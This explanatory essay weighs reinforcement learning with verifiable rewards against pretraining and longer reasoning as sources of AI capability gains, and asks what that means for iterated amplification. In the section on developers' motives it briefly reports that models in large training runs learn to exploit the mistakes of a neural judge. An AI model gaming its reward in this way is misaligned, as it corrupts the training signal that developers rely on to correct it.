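# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, pretraining scaling, and the prospects of iterated amplification

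## The question, and what a reader needs to follow it

Developers build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They first train a neural network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since late 2024, that further training has included a growing amount of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Iterated amplification is an older proposal for making models more capable. Many copies of a model work together on a hard problem, a developer trains the model to reach the group's answer alone, and the cycle repeats. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

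Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, connected the two methods in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the alignment discussion takes place. His impression was that language models, even after training on nearly all human output, reason too poorly for amplification to make them arbitrarily capable, and that AI companies were therefore relying mainly on RLVR. He asked whether this was wrong and, if not, what to conclude from it. One reply cites Kimi K2, a Chinese model that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates to July 2025, so the exchange is from that month or later.

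Dai's comment contains three claims, which need different evidence. The first, that models reason too poorly for unlimited amplification, is a prediction about what would happen if someone ran the process. The word "arbitrary" makes this prediction easier to satisfy than it looks. It would still be correct if the process took models well past the best human experts and then stalled. The second claim, that companies use RLVR for this reason, is about motives as well as practice, and companies could have had other motives, such as the ease of checking code by machine. The third, that all this rules out an approach to alignment for the foreseeable future, depends on how much amplification the approach needs. A plan in which a group of copies supervises a slightly stronger model needs much less than one in which the group must match any intellect whatever.

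He also offered three diagnoses. The first is that the problem lies in language models, either in their architecture or in how developers train them, in which case a better model could revive amplification. The second is that the problem lies in human reasoning. Amplification has an idealised form called HCH, a tree of people who can each pass sub-questions to further people. If that tree would get stuck, so would a model that copied human reasoning perfectly. Dai's third diagnosis is that perhaps no reasoner can become arbitrarily capable just by thinking more and learning from its own thoughts. For example, geographers in a locked room can work out a great deal from what they already know, but they can't deduce the depth of a lake that nobody has measured.

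These diagnoses can all be partly true, but they call for different responses. If the problem is the models, researchers should repeat the experiment with each new generation. If it is human reasoning, they should look for training signals that do not come from imitating people, such as the one RLVR provides. If it is reasoning itself, every method will eventually need information from the world, through measurements, tests or experiments, however cleverly the copies are organised.

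### How a language model gets its abilities

In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, following a proof makes it easier to guess the last line. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers and news, and excluded text generated by language models. In issue 417 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2025) gives about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and for the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, 30 trillion for Llama 4, and up to 35 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen coding models. One of the replies to Dai estimated the world's stock of high-quality web text at no more than about 160 trillion tokens. These training sets are roughly a tenth to a fifth of that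 size, so "nearly all human output" is a loose description. Dai's argument still holds, because the models were trained on vastly more text than any person has read and, on his account, still reason too poorly.

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how prediction improves as a developer spends more on pretraining. Researchers measure the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better. In a simple form the law reads

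L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations), E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. The exponent b is what matters for the budget. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and halving that part would take roughly a million times the compute. So a law of this kind promises dependable progress at a steeply rising price.

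Loss also doesn't directly measure any particular skill. It averages over everything in the text, including many easy tokens, so a small drop in the average may come with a large improvement on one kind of task and no change on another. Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, credits larger pretraining runs with rapid advances in ability. On the hardest reasoning tasks, however, Snell finds that performance improves far too slowly with pretraining alone to reach a reasonable level at any practical scale. This is one reason developers looked for other ways to use compute.

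The base model is the model that pretraining produces, before any reinforcement learning. It has been trained to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Much of what later training brings out may already be present in it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improving Pretraining* that developers usually add reasoning ability late, although the patterns a model learns earlier strongly shape what it can do. They propose using finished models to improve the pretraining of new ones. Microsoft AI adds a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, called mid-training, which gives extra weight to science, mathematics and code so that the later reinforcement learning has a strong foundation. Because of practices like these, when an experimenter compares a model before and after RLVR, the earlier version may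 already have had a good deal of preparation for it, which makes the comparison less clean than the name "base model" suggests.

In RLVR, the developer gives the model a problem, such as finding the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out some reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the kind of output that earned the reward more likely. For code, the checker can run the model's program against a set of tests, so many different solutions can count as right. The method suits tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the everyday example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many trials but checking a finished grid takes almost no effort. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully.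 OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer questions. Developers pay for a training run once, but they pay for inference every time somebody asks a question. A model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning, making several separate attempts, or running as several copies that divide the work. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out a good one. The effects of RLVR and inference compute are hard to separate in practice because, as Lambert notes, heavy reinforcement learning often leaves a model writing more tokens per answer, and longer answers correlate with better results. A higher score after RLVR may therefore come partly from better reasoning per token and partly from more tokens.

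Iterated amplification uses inference compute to produce training data. Suppose a woman has an hour to decide whether to buy an old house, and any number of assistants. One assistant reads the surveyor's report, another works out the monthly payments, and another looks through the flood records. The assistant with the report gives a passage about the roof timbers to yet another assistant. The buyer reads none of these documents. She combines the assistants' short answers to her questions into a decision she could not have reached alone in an hour. This step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, a developer can collect many such questions with the groups' answers and train a single model to give those answers directly. The new model then takes over the assistants' jobs, so the next group starts out more capable.

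Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) poses the central problem of how to build a better policy from a given policy A, where a policy is some way of choosing what to do. The procedure may run any number of agents that use A, and people may contribute their own thinking and any other tools they have, but it must finish within a time limit, which Christiano set at one day to make the problem concrete. In his conclusion, he judged amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. *My understanding of Paul Christiano's iterated amplification AI safety research agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) describes the product of the distillation step as a faster but slightly weaker AI, so repeated rounds improve the AI only if the group of agents gains more in each round than distillation loses.

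The question matters for alignment because of where the training signal comes from. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook account, describes amplification as enhancing an overseer, human or AI, so that it can handle tasks beyond any single overseer and supply better training signals for the next model. In its pure form, the scheme doesn't need known correct answers. The model learns to match the amplified overseer's conclusions, including any that are wrong. RLVR uses a checker outside the model to catch wrong answers, but a checker that tests only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

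### What "main driver" can mean

People who disagree about whether RLVR is now the main driver of AI capability are often answering different questions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that RLVR had become the de facto new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lambert recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake whose bulk was unsupervised learning, the family that includes pretraining. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning has since become "load-bearing". Karpathy and Lambert could both be right even if RLVR takes a small part of the budget and pretraining still determines how good a model can get.

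One meaning is the share of training compute, which anyone with access to a developer's records could calculate. But this share measures effort, so a stage can have a large share and still yield little.

Another meaning is RLVR's share of recent gains on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which developers compare models. This is closer to what most people care about, but the share depends on the order in which improvements are counted, because RLVR can add more to a better base model. In an invented example, an old base model scores 5 percent on a test, and 10 percent after RLVR. A new base model scores 20 percent, and 60 percent after the same RLVR. The total gain, from the old base model to the new model with RLVR, is 55 points. If RLVR is counted first, it accounts for 5 of those points, or 9 percent of the gain. If the better base model is counted first, RLVR accounts for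 40 points, or 73 percent. The scores don't determine which order is right. Real models probably show this interaction too. Lambert reports that several sources found reinforcement learning for reasoning to be viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that the base model had to reach a certain level before the method could do much.

Benchmarks also bias the comparison toward RLVR. Tests that a program can grade are convenient for researchers, but they are also the kind of task RLVR can train on. Scores on these tests may overstate how much RLVR has improved models at work that no program can grade.

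"Main driver" can also mean the input that sets the ceiling, so that progress would halt if developers stopped improving it. If RLVR only makes reliable what the base model could already do once in a hundred tries, pretraining sets the ceiling, even if RLVR uses most of the compute and produces most of the latest gains. If RLVR can create abilities that the base model lacked, the ceiling may depend on the supply of good problems and checkers. Dai's worry about amplification is about ceilings, whereas the evidence that companies favour RLVR mostly concerns spending and recent gains.

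For the same reason, the two halves of Dai's question are independent. RLVR could dominate even if amplification worked well, because a company with many automatically checkable problems has an accurate training signal that is easy to produce, and good reason to use it. Amplification could also fail even if RLVR mattered little and most progress came from larger pretraining runs and longer thinking. Showing that developers spend a lot of compute on RLVR therefore does not show that amplification stalls. It would do so only if developers had considered amplification and rejected it because models reasoned too poorly. Dai was asking a question and gave no evidence that they had.

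## The view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the main driver

The main evidence for RLVR is that developers have several times improved a model greatly while mostly keeping its pretraining the same. How far these results generalise depends on the training loop, in which a model can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer is training a model on a competition problem whose answer is 204. The developer samples eight solutions from the model, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program compares each solution's final answer with 204 and awards 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely, and moves on to the next problem.

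DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, answer i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer then gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These numbers are the weights with which the update pushes an answer's tokens up or down. A lone success among eight would get +2.65, so rarer successes get a harder push. With no correct answers, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right.

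Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to the correct answer, 204, is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. GRPO also limits how far training changes the model. It caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing the probability of an answer, and it penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

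When all the sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, and this case matters most for the larger argument. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will produce at least one success in about 15 percent of groups of sixteen. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, that falls to 0.16 percent, and nearly all the compute used on the problem is wasted. Developers therefore need a base model that sometimes succeeds, and problems that are neither hopeless nor too easy for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from dropping problems on which all the sampled answers earned the same reward, and from retiring problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time.

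Developers also disagree about details of the formula. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, left out the division by the standard deviation when it trained its model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every answer in a group is equally correct, the division hugely magnifies small differences in behaviour. If seven correct answers score 1.00 and an eighth scores 1.01 for slightly neater style, the division gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the advantage and found little difference in performance, so the choice seems to matter more for side effects like this one than for how much the model learns.

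### What a small amount of it did for DeepSeek

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, remains an unusually clean demonstration of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company skipped the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked examples, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, code and logic. The model earned two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

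On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised this to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base with extra stages, including worked examples and rewards for answers that people prefer. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but 87.6 against R1-Zero's 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. So reinforcement learning with a checker produced nearly all of R1's mathematical ability but left R1-Zero a poor assistant.

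Two things make it harder to credit reinforcement learning with all of R1-Zero's gains. Its answers grew much longer during training, and when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in the run, both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from inference compute, which the model learned to use. The base model was also better prepared than the label "pure reinforcement learning" suggests. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. Whether reinforcement learning also adds abilities that the pretrained model lacked is a separate dispute.

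The training also used little compute. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, had earlier estimated about 20 percent for R1, assuming that its training generated some 2 trillion tokens. That looks too high, at least for R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million answers would have totaled about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every one had run to the length limit. If the lower figure is right, the result is strong evidence for RLVR, because reinforcement learning took the model from failing most AIME problems to solving most of them using less than a twenty-fifth as much compute as pretraining.

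### Eighteen months on one base model

Kourabi and Patel (2026) make the boldest claim about a leading developer. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved only through post-training and more reinforcement learning. If they are right, this is close to a natural experiment, because the base model stayed fixed while the later training grew, and OpenAI kept up with competitors that were spending heavily on pretraining.

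Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, though the two models were released only four months apart. It infers this from a graph in which OpenAI showed AIME scores rising with compute. OpenAI did not specify which kind of compute, but Epoch AI reasons that it must be reinforcement learning compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph used about ten thousand times less than o3 and still scored around 25 percent. If the graph showed total training compute, a model with so little would have done very badly on AIME.

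The OpenAI case is strong but has weaknesses. The claim about GPT-4o comes from outside the company, and OpenAI's own records could refute it. "Post-training" covers more than RLVR, and the newer models also spend longer reasoning when they answer. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI fed data from its post-training projects back into mid-training, which improved performance broadly, so the base model changed somewhat. They also report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs in the same period. If they are right about the base model, the episode shows that a company could stay near the front for a year and a half without a new one.

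### How large the share has become

If RLVR is the main driver in the sense that it takes most of the compute, developers' compute budgets should show it. xAI made the best-known claim of this kind in July 2025. Its *Grok 4* (2025) reported that xAI had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using more than ten times as much compute as before, and had expanded its verifiable training data from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the increase as tenfold over Grok 3. The launch presentation emphasized parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining, which TBPN Digest's *grok 4 launches at the ai frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) describes as equal spending on the two stages. The claim is hard to check because, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts,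 Questionable Behavior* pointed out soon after the launch, xAI had not published a model card or described how it built the model. "At pretraining scale" might also mean that reinforcement learning used as many chips as pretraining, rather than as many operations.

Cursor has since given higher figures. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026) that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from that base. For the next version, released in May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85 percent of the compute went into "additional training and RL". If both figures use the same accounting, Cursor's own training grew from about three times the compute in the base to nearly six times. The score on the harder tasks in CursorBench, the company's test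 built from real coding sessions, rose from 52.2 to 63.2 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 61.7 to 69.3 percent. Both versions started from the same Kimi checkpoint, so this is another case of large gains on an unchanged base, and here the developer has disclosed the base.

Cursor's 85 percent, however, includes continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting tokens in a large body of code. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning run. The copies that predicted code better before the run earned more reward after it. So even at a company that puts most of its compute into later training, some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from next-token prediction.

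Estimates for other developers are much lower. The table compares the compute used for later training with the compute used to train the base model. The percentages for Cursor are calculated from the shares above.

| Model | Later training, relative to the base | Source of the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues | reinforcement learning |
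| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel | all post-training at launch |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | roughly 100% | xAI | reinforcement learning |
| Qwen models (as of January 2026) | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel | all post-training |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | about 300% | Robinson, in Digital Applied | continued pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | about 570% | Cursor | continued pretraining and reinforcement learning |

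These figures don't support a claim about the whole industry. Cursor's are the highest partly because another company had already paid for the base model, and because Cursor wanted a model specialized in coding, where a program can often check the results. Kourabi and Patel estimate that reinforcement learning's share was very small for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They think Google has since raised it for Gemini 3, though it was still small compared with other developers' shares.

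Other disclosures from 2026 describe growth in reinforcement learning without giving its share of training. Luo Fuli, who heads Xiaomi's language models, said that training MiMo-V2.6 probably included the largest single reinforcement learning run for an open model so far, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). The model's Pro version led all open models on a widely used index of general ability when it came out in September. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning, including on tasks held out of training, but called pretraining the foundation for the rest. Meta said it had significantly increased training compute on coding tasks and used a wider variety of training environments for a later version, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse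 Spark 1.2*. These companies are all describing their own products, but their accounts agree that new effort is going into reinforcement learning.

These announcements also use "reinforcement learning" to mean more than RLVR. Cursor rewards Composer 2 for succinct code and good engineering practice as well as for correctness. Human experts write scoring guides for tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, and in some cases grade the answers themselves. The share of training that a program can strictly verify is therefore smaller than the headline figures, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

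### How far the gains can be extended

A company that plans to spend a hundred times more on RLVR needs to know what it will get. Khatri and colleagues ran the first large systematic study of this, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They fitted the pass rate R to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

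R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R_0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. B was close to 2 for their best recipe. With that value, a run has made 80 percent of its eventual gain at twice C_mid, 94 percent at four times and 98 percent at eight times. The last of these doublings uses as much compute as the entire run before it and adds about 4 percent of the eventual gain.

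The curve also predicted well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the later measurements fell close to the line. This made the study useful to supporters of this view. Developers had long been able to forecast pretraining from small runs, and the study gave them a way to do the same for reinforcement learning, at least on problems similar to those used in training.

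The ceiling is a bigger problem for the view that RLVR can sustain progress alone. It changed with the training recipe, and it rose when the researchers allowed longer answers or used a larger model. The larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. But each curve describes one model trained repeatedly on the same set of problems. A company that keeps adding problems and replacing its base model need not stay under any one of these ceilings, so the study is evidence against adding more compute to a fixed setup rather than against RLVR as developers practise it.

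Most runs may never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it usually appears only late, beyond the reach of most training with limited compute, and that a simpler law describes the earlier part:

R(C) = R_0 + b · log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the slope. Both laws fitted the runs in that work very well. Extrapolation held up to about twice the compute in mathematics and was less reliable for coding and planning, which is a short distance for a company planning a hundredfold increase. Under this law each tenfold increase buys the same number of points. Going from 1 percent of the pretraining budget to parity buys two such increases, and after that the easy growth is over. Epoch AI made this point in 2025. Reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every few months only until it caught up with the largest training runs,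 and would then have to slow to the growth of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase every four months is three a year. Fourfold growth is about 0.6 of one. Some of what RLVR achieved in 2025 was therefore a one-off, the benefit of starting from almost nothing.

### Why developers made the shift

That low starting point is a good reason for the shift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A tenfold increase in pretraining at that time would have cost a leading company hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It therefore made sense to fund the cheaper option first, whatever a company expected in the long run.

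Pretraining was meanwhile getting harder to extend, because good text is limited and the largest training sets already used a noticeable part of it. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, at many times the price of GPT-4o. The reception was mixed, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its API within months. This is weaker evidence that pretraining had stopped producing gains than many people took it to be. GPT-4.5 lacked the reasoning training that o1 had, so users were comparing a large base with little reinforcement learning to smaller models with a lot of it. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI had "pretraining problems" and had fixed them by January 2026. If so, OpenAI relied on one base for so long partly because it had to, and that reliance is better evidence of OpenAI's difficulties than of the limits of pretraining. Cursor is now training a much larger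 model from scratch with ten times the total compute, so it presumably doesn't think the old base is good enough.

At first, checkers were readily available, because mathematics problems come with answers and software comes with tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. It kept a change as a training task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing that had worked before broke. About 21,000 remained. In other domains, training environments have to be built, and more than 35 companies now sell them, including replicas of shopping and delivery websites at about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas. They cost little compared with a training run, but building them is slower than downloading text from the internet and takes a lot of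 labour for a method whose appeal was that it needs so little human input.

DeepSeek's gains from reinforcement learning closely tracked how well results could be checked. Its researchers say they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because the tests took too long to run, and that R1 therefore improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks. Writing was difficult because they had no reliable way to score it.

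Reinforcement learning improved models at low cost, text for pretraining was scarce, and checkers were readily available. These reasons are enough to explain the shift without Dai's suggestion about amplification. Even someone who believed in amplification in January 2025 would still have done the reinforcement learning first.

DeepSeek's stated reasons are closest to Dai's. *DeepSeek-R1* says that training a model to replicate human thought caps its performance at the level of the human examples, and DeepSeek's researchers hoped that free exploration would find better ways of reasoning. This resembles Dai's second diagnosis, that the problem is human reasoning. But they were arguing against copying worked solutions written by people, and an amplified group is supposed to produce better solutions than any one person or copy would. They also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning,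 because in large training runs the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. That is a more serious problem for amplification, which relies on models' judgement wherever no outside checker exists. However, DeepSeek was referring to reward models, which are single networks trained to give scores, not to a group of copies that can spend a day examining an answer.

Companies are still interested in making copies of a model work together. xAI sells a version of Grok 4 that considers several hypotheses in parallel, and Meta offers a mode in which several agents reason side by side and score higher on hard tests. These products use the extra reasoning to answer customers. They don't show whether anyone has tried to train on the results round after round without a checker. A record of a developer trying this and abandoning it for RLVR would support Dai's causal claim. The reasons DeepSeek and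 Amodei gave publicly are about cost, human examples and unreliable judges.

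## The view that pretraining and longer thinking still carry most of the gain

Reinforcement learning made the models of 2025 much better at mathematics, but also made their answers much longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the improvement came from the longer answers. If he is right, developers must pay for most of the gain each time a customer asks a question, however little they spent on training.

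Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of AI companies' hardware and model sizes on LessWrong, defends pretraining. He thinks a shortage of suitable chips held back larger base models, and that they began to return in 2026. Ord, by contrast, thinks pretraining had largely stalled as a source of practical gains, so longer thinking and larger base models need separate arguments.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

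Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had trained the newer model from the older one. He plotted both models' scores against the number of tokens they wrote, on a logarithmic axis. Sonnet 3.7's scores at different thinking lengths fell close to a straight line, and the older model's score was slightly below that line. Ord treated this gap as the improvement from reinforcement learning at equal length, and the rise along the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score as the improvement from longer thinking.

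| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier split the gain roughly in half by comparing the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, and Ord's method corrects for this.

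The 82 percent measures the part of the gain that costs money at every use. Sonnet 3.7 would not necessarily have kept that much of its improvement without reinforcement learning, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to do so. Neither the training nor the extra tokens would have produced the 28-point gain alone, so the share credited to each depends on which is counted first, as with better base models and RLVR.

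### What the o1 chart implies

Sonnet 3.7 was an early reasoning model. To estimate what further reinforcement learning would bring, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) uses two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Each graph covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

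A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20 to about 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning took it from about 33 to about 66 percent. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the gains per step were

- inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points
- reinforcement learning: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points

Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so reinforcement learning needs four tenfold increases in compute, or 10,000 times as much, to go from 20 to 80 percent. Without his rounding, at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the same gain takes 3.6 increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. The number of increases is an exponent, so a small error in reading the slope causes a large error in the compute estimate.

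In a later OpenAI graph covering the training of o1 and then o3, the AIME score rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. That is 15.5 points per tenfold step, which gives some support to the higher figure. Ord also checked the rule that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference. If it holds, ten times the training should help as much as about three times the thinking (the square root of 10 is 3.2). This fits o3, which had about ten times o1's reinforcement learning and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, but Ord can't use this to confirm the rule because he inferred from that advantage that GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning.

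The main published reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the graphs contain few points, and that outsiders can't see details that often change such trends. The first objection is weaker than the others because Ord's preprint reproduces a version of the o1 chart with relative compute figures, which are enough to calculate a slope. The small number of points remains a problem, as does having only one company's data.

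Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one scaling study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with an improved recipe as with DeepSeek's GRPO. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. The study used far less compute than o1 did, so the ratio may not apply to o1. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch AI thinks that better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably steepened the curve since. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as an estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025.

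### What happens to the cost after parity

Even a poor return was a bargain while reinforcement learning was cheap. If r is the compute used for reinforcement learning divided by the compute used for pretraining, increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

At r = 0.01 the total grows by 9 percent. At r = 1, where the two stages are equal, it grows 5.5-fold, and at higher values the growth approaches tenfold. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the industry had scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. xAI had claimed that the two stages were equal for Grok 4, and he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far from that point. He therefore expected that scaling reinforcement learning another ten or a hundred times would bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which further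 increases would no longer be cheap.

Ord's most dramatic number combines several estimates. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier analyses, one of them based on board games, found that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in inference, or three tenfold steps. Ord doubles this to six steps for reinforcement learning, so another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He calculates that xAI would need five new data centres for every GPU it had, and five years of the world's electricity. The estimate is fragile because it combines a ratio from one setting with a slope from another, and an error in either would change the exponent.

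### One reward after thousands of tokens

Ord had already proposed a reason why reinforcement learning is inefficient in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model sees the correct token after each prediction. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model already knows how common each token is. Late in pretraining, when the model can predict most of the text, each new token supplies about 3 bits.

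In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail checker, the model writes a whole solution and then gets a single verdict. If it passes with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to one bit when the model passes half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred tries. DeepSeek-R1's first version wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, so it received less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For long software tasks, where a model might write a million tokens before anyone checks the result, the figure falls below a millionth.

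Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a developer can raise them by scoring partial success. The information also differs in value. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little use.

DeepSeek's results show how much that last qualification matters. R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Pretraining its base model supplied about 5.5 terabytes, assuming 3 bits a token. R1-Zero's AIME score still rose a lot during reinforcement learning. A few bits can produce a large gain if they select among abilities the model already has, so the number of bits can't predict the size of the gain.

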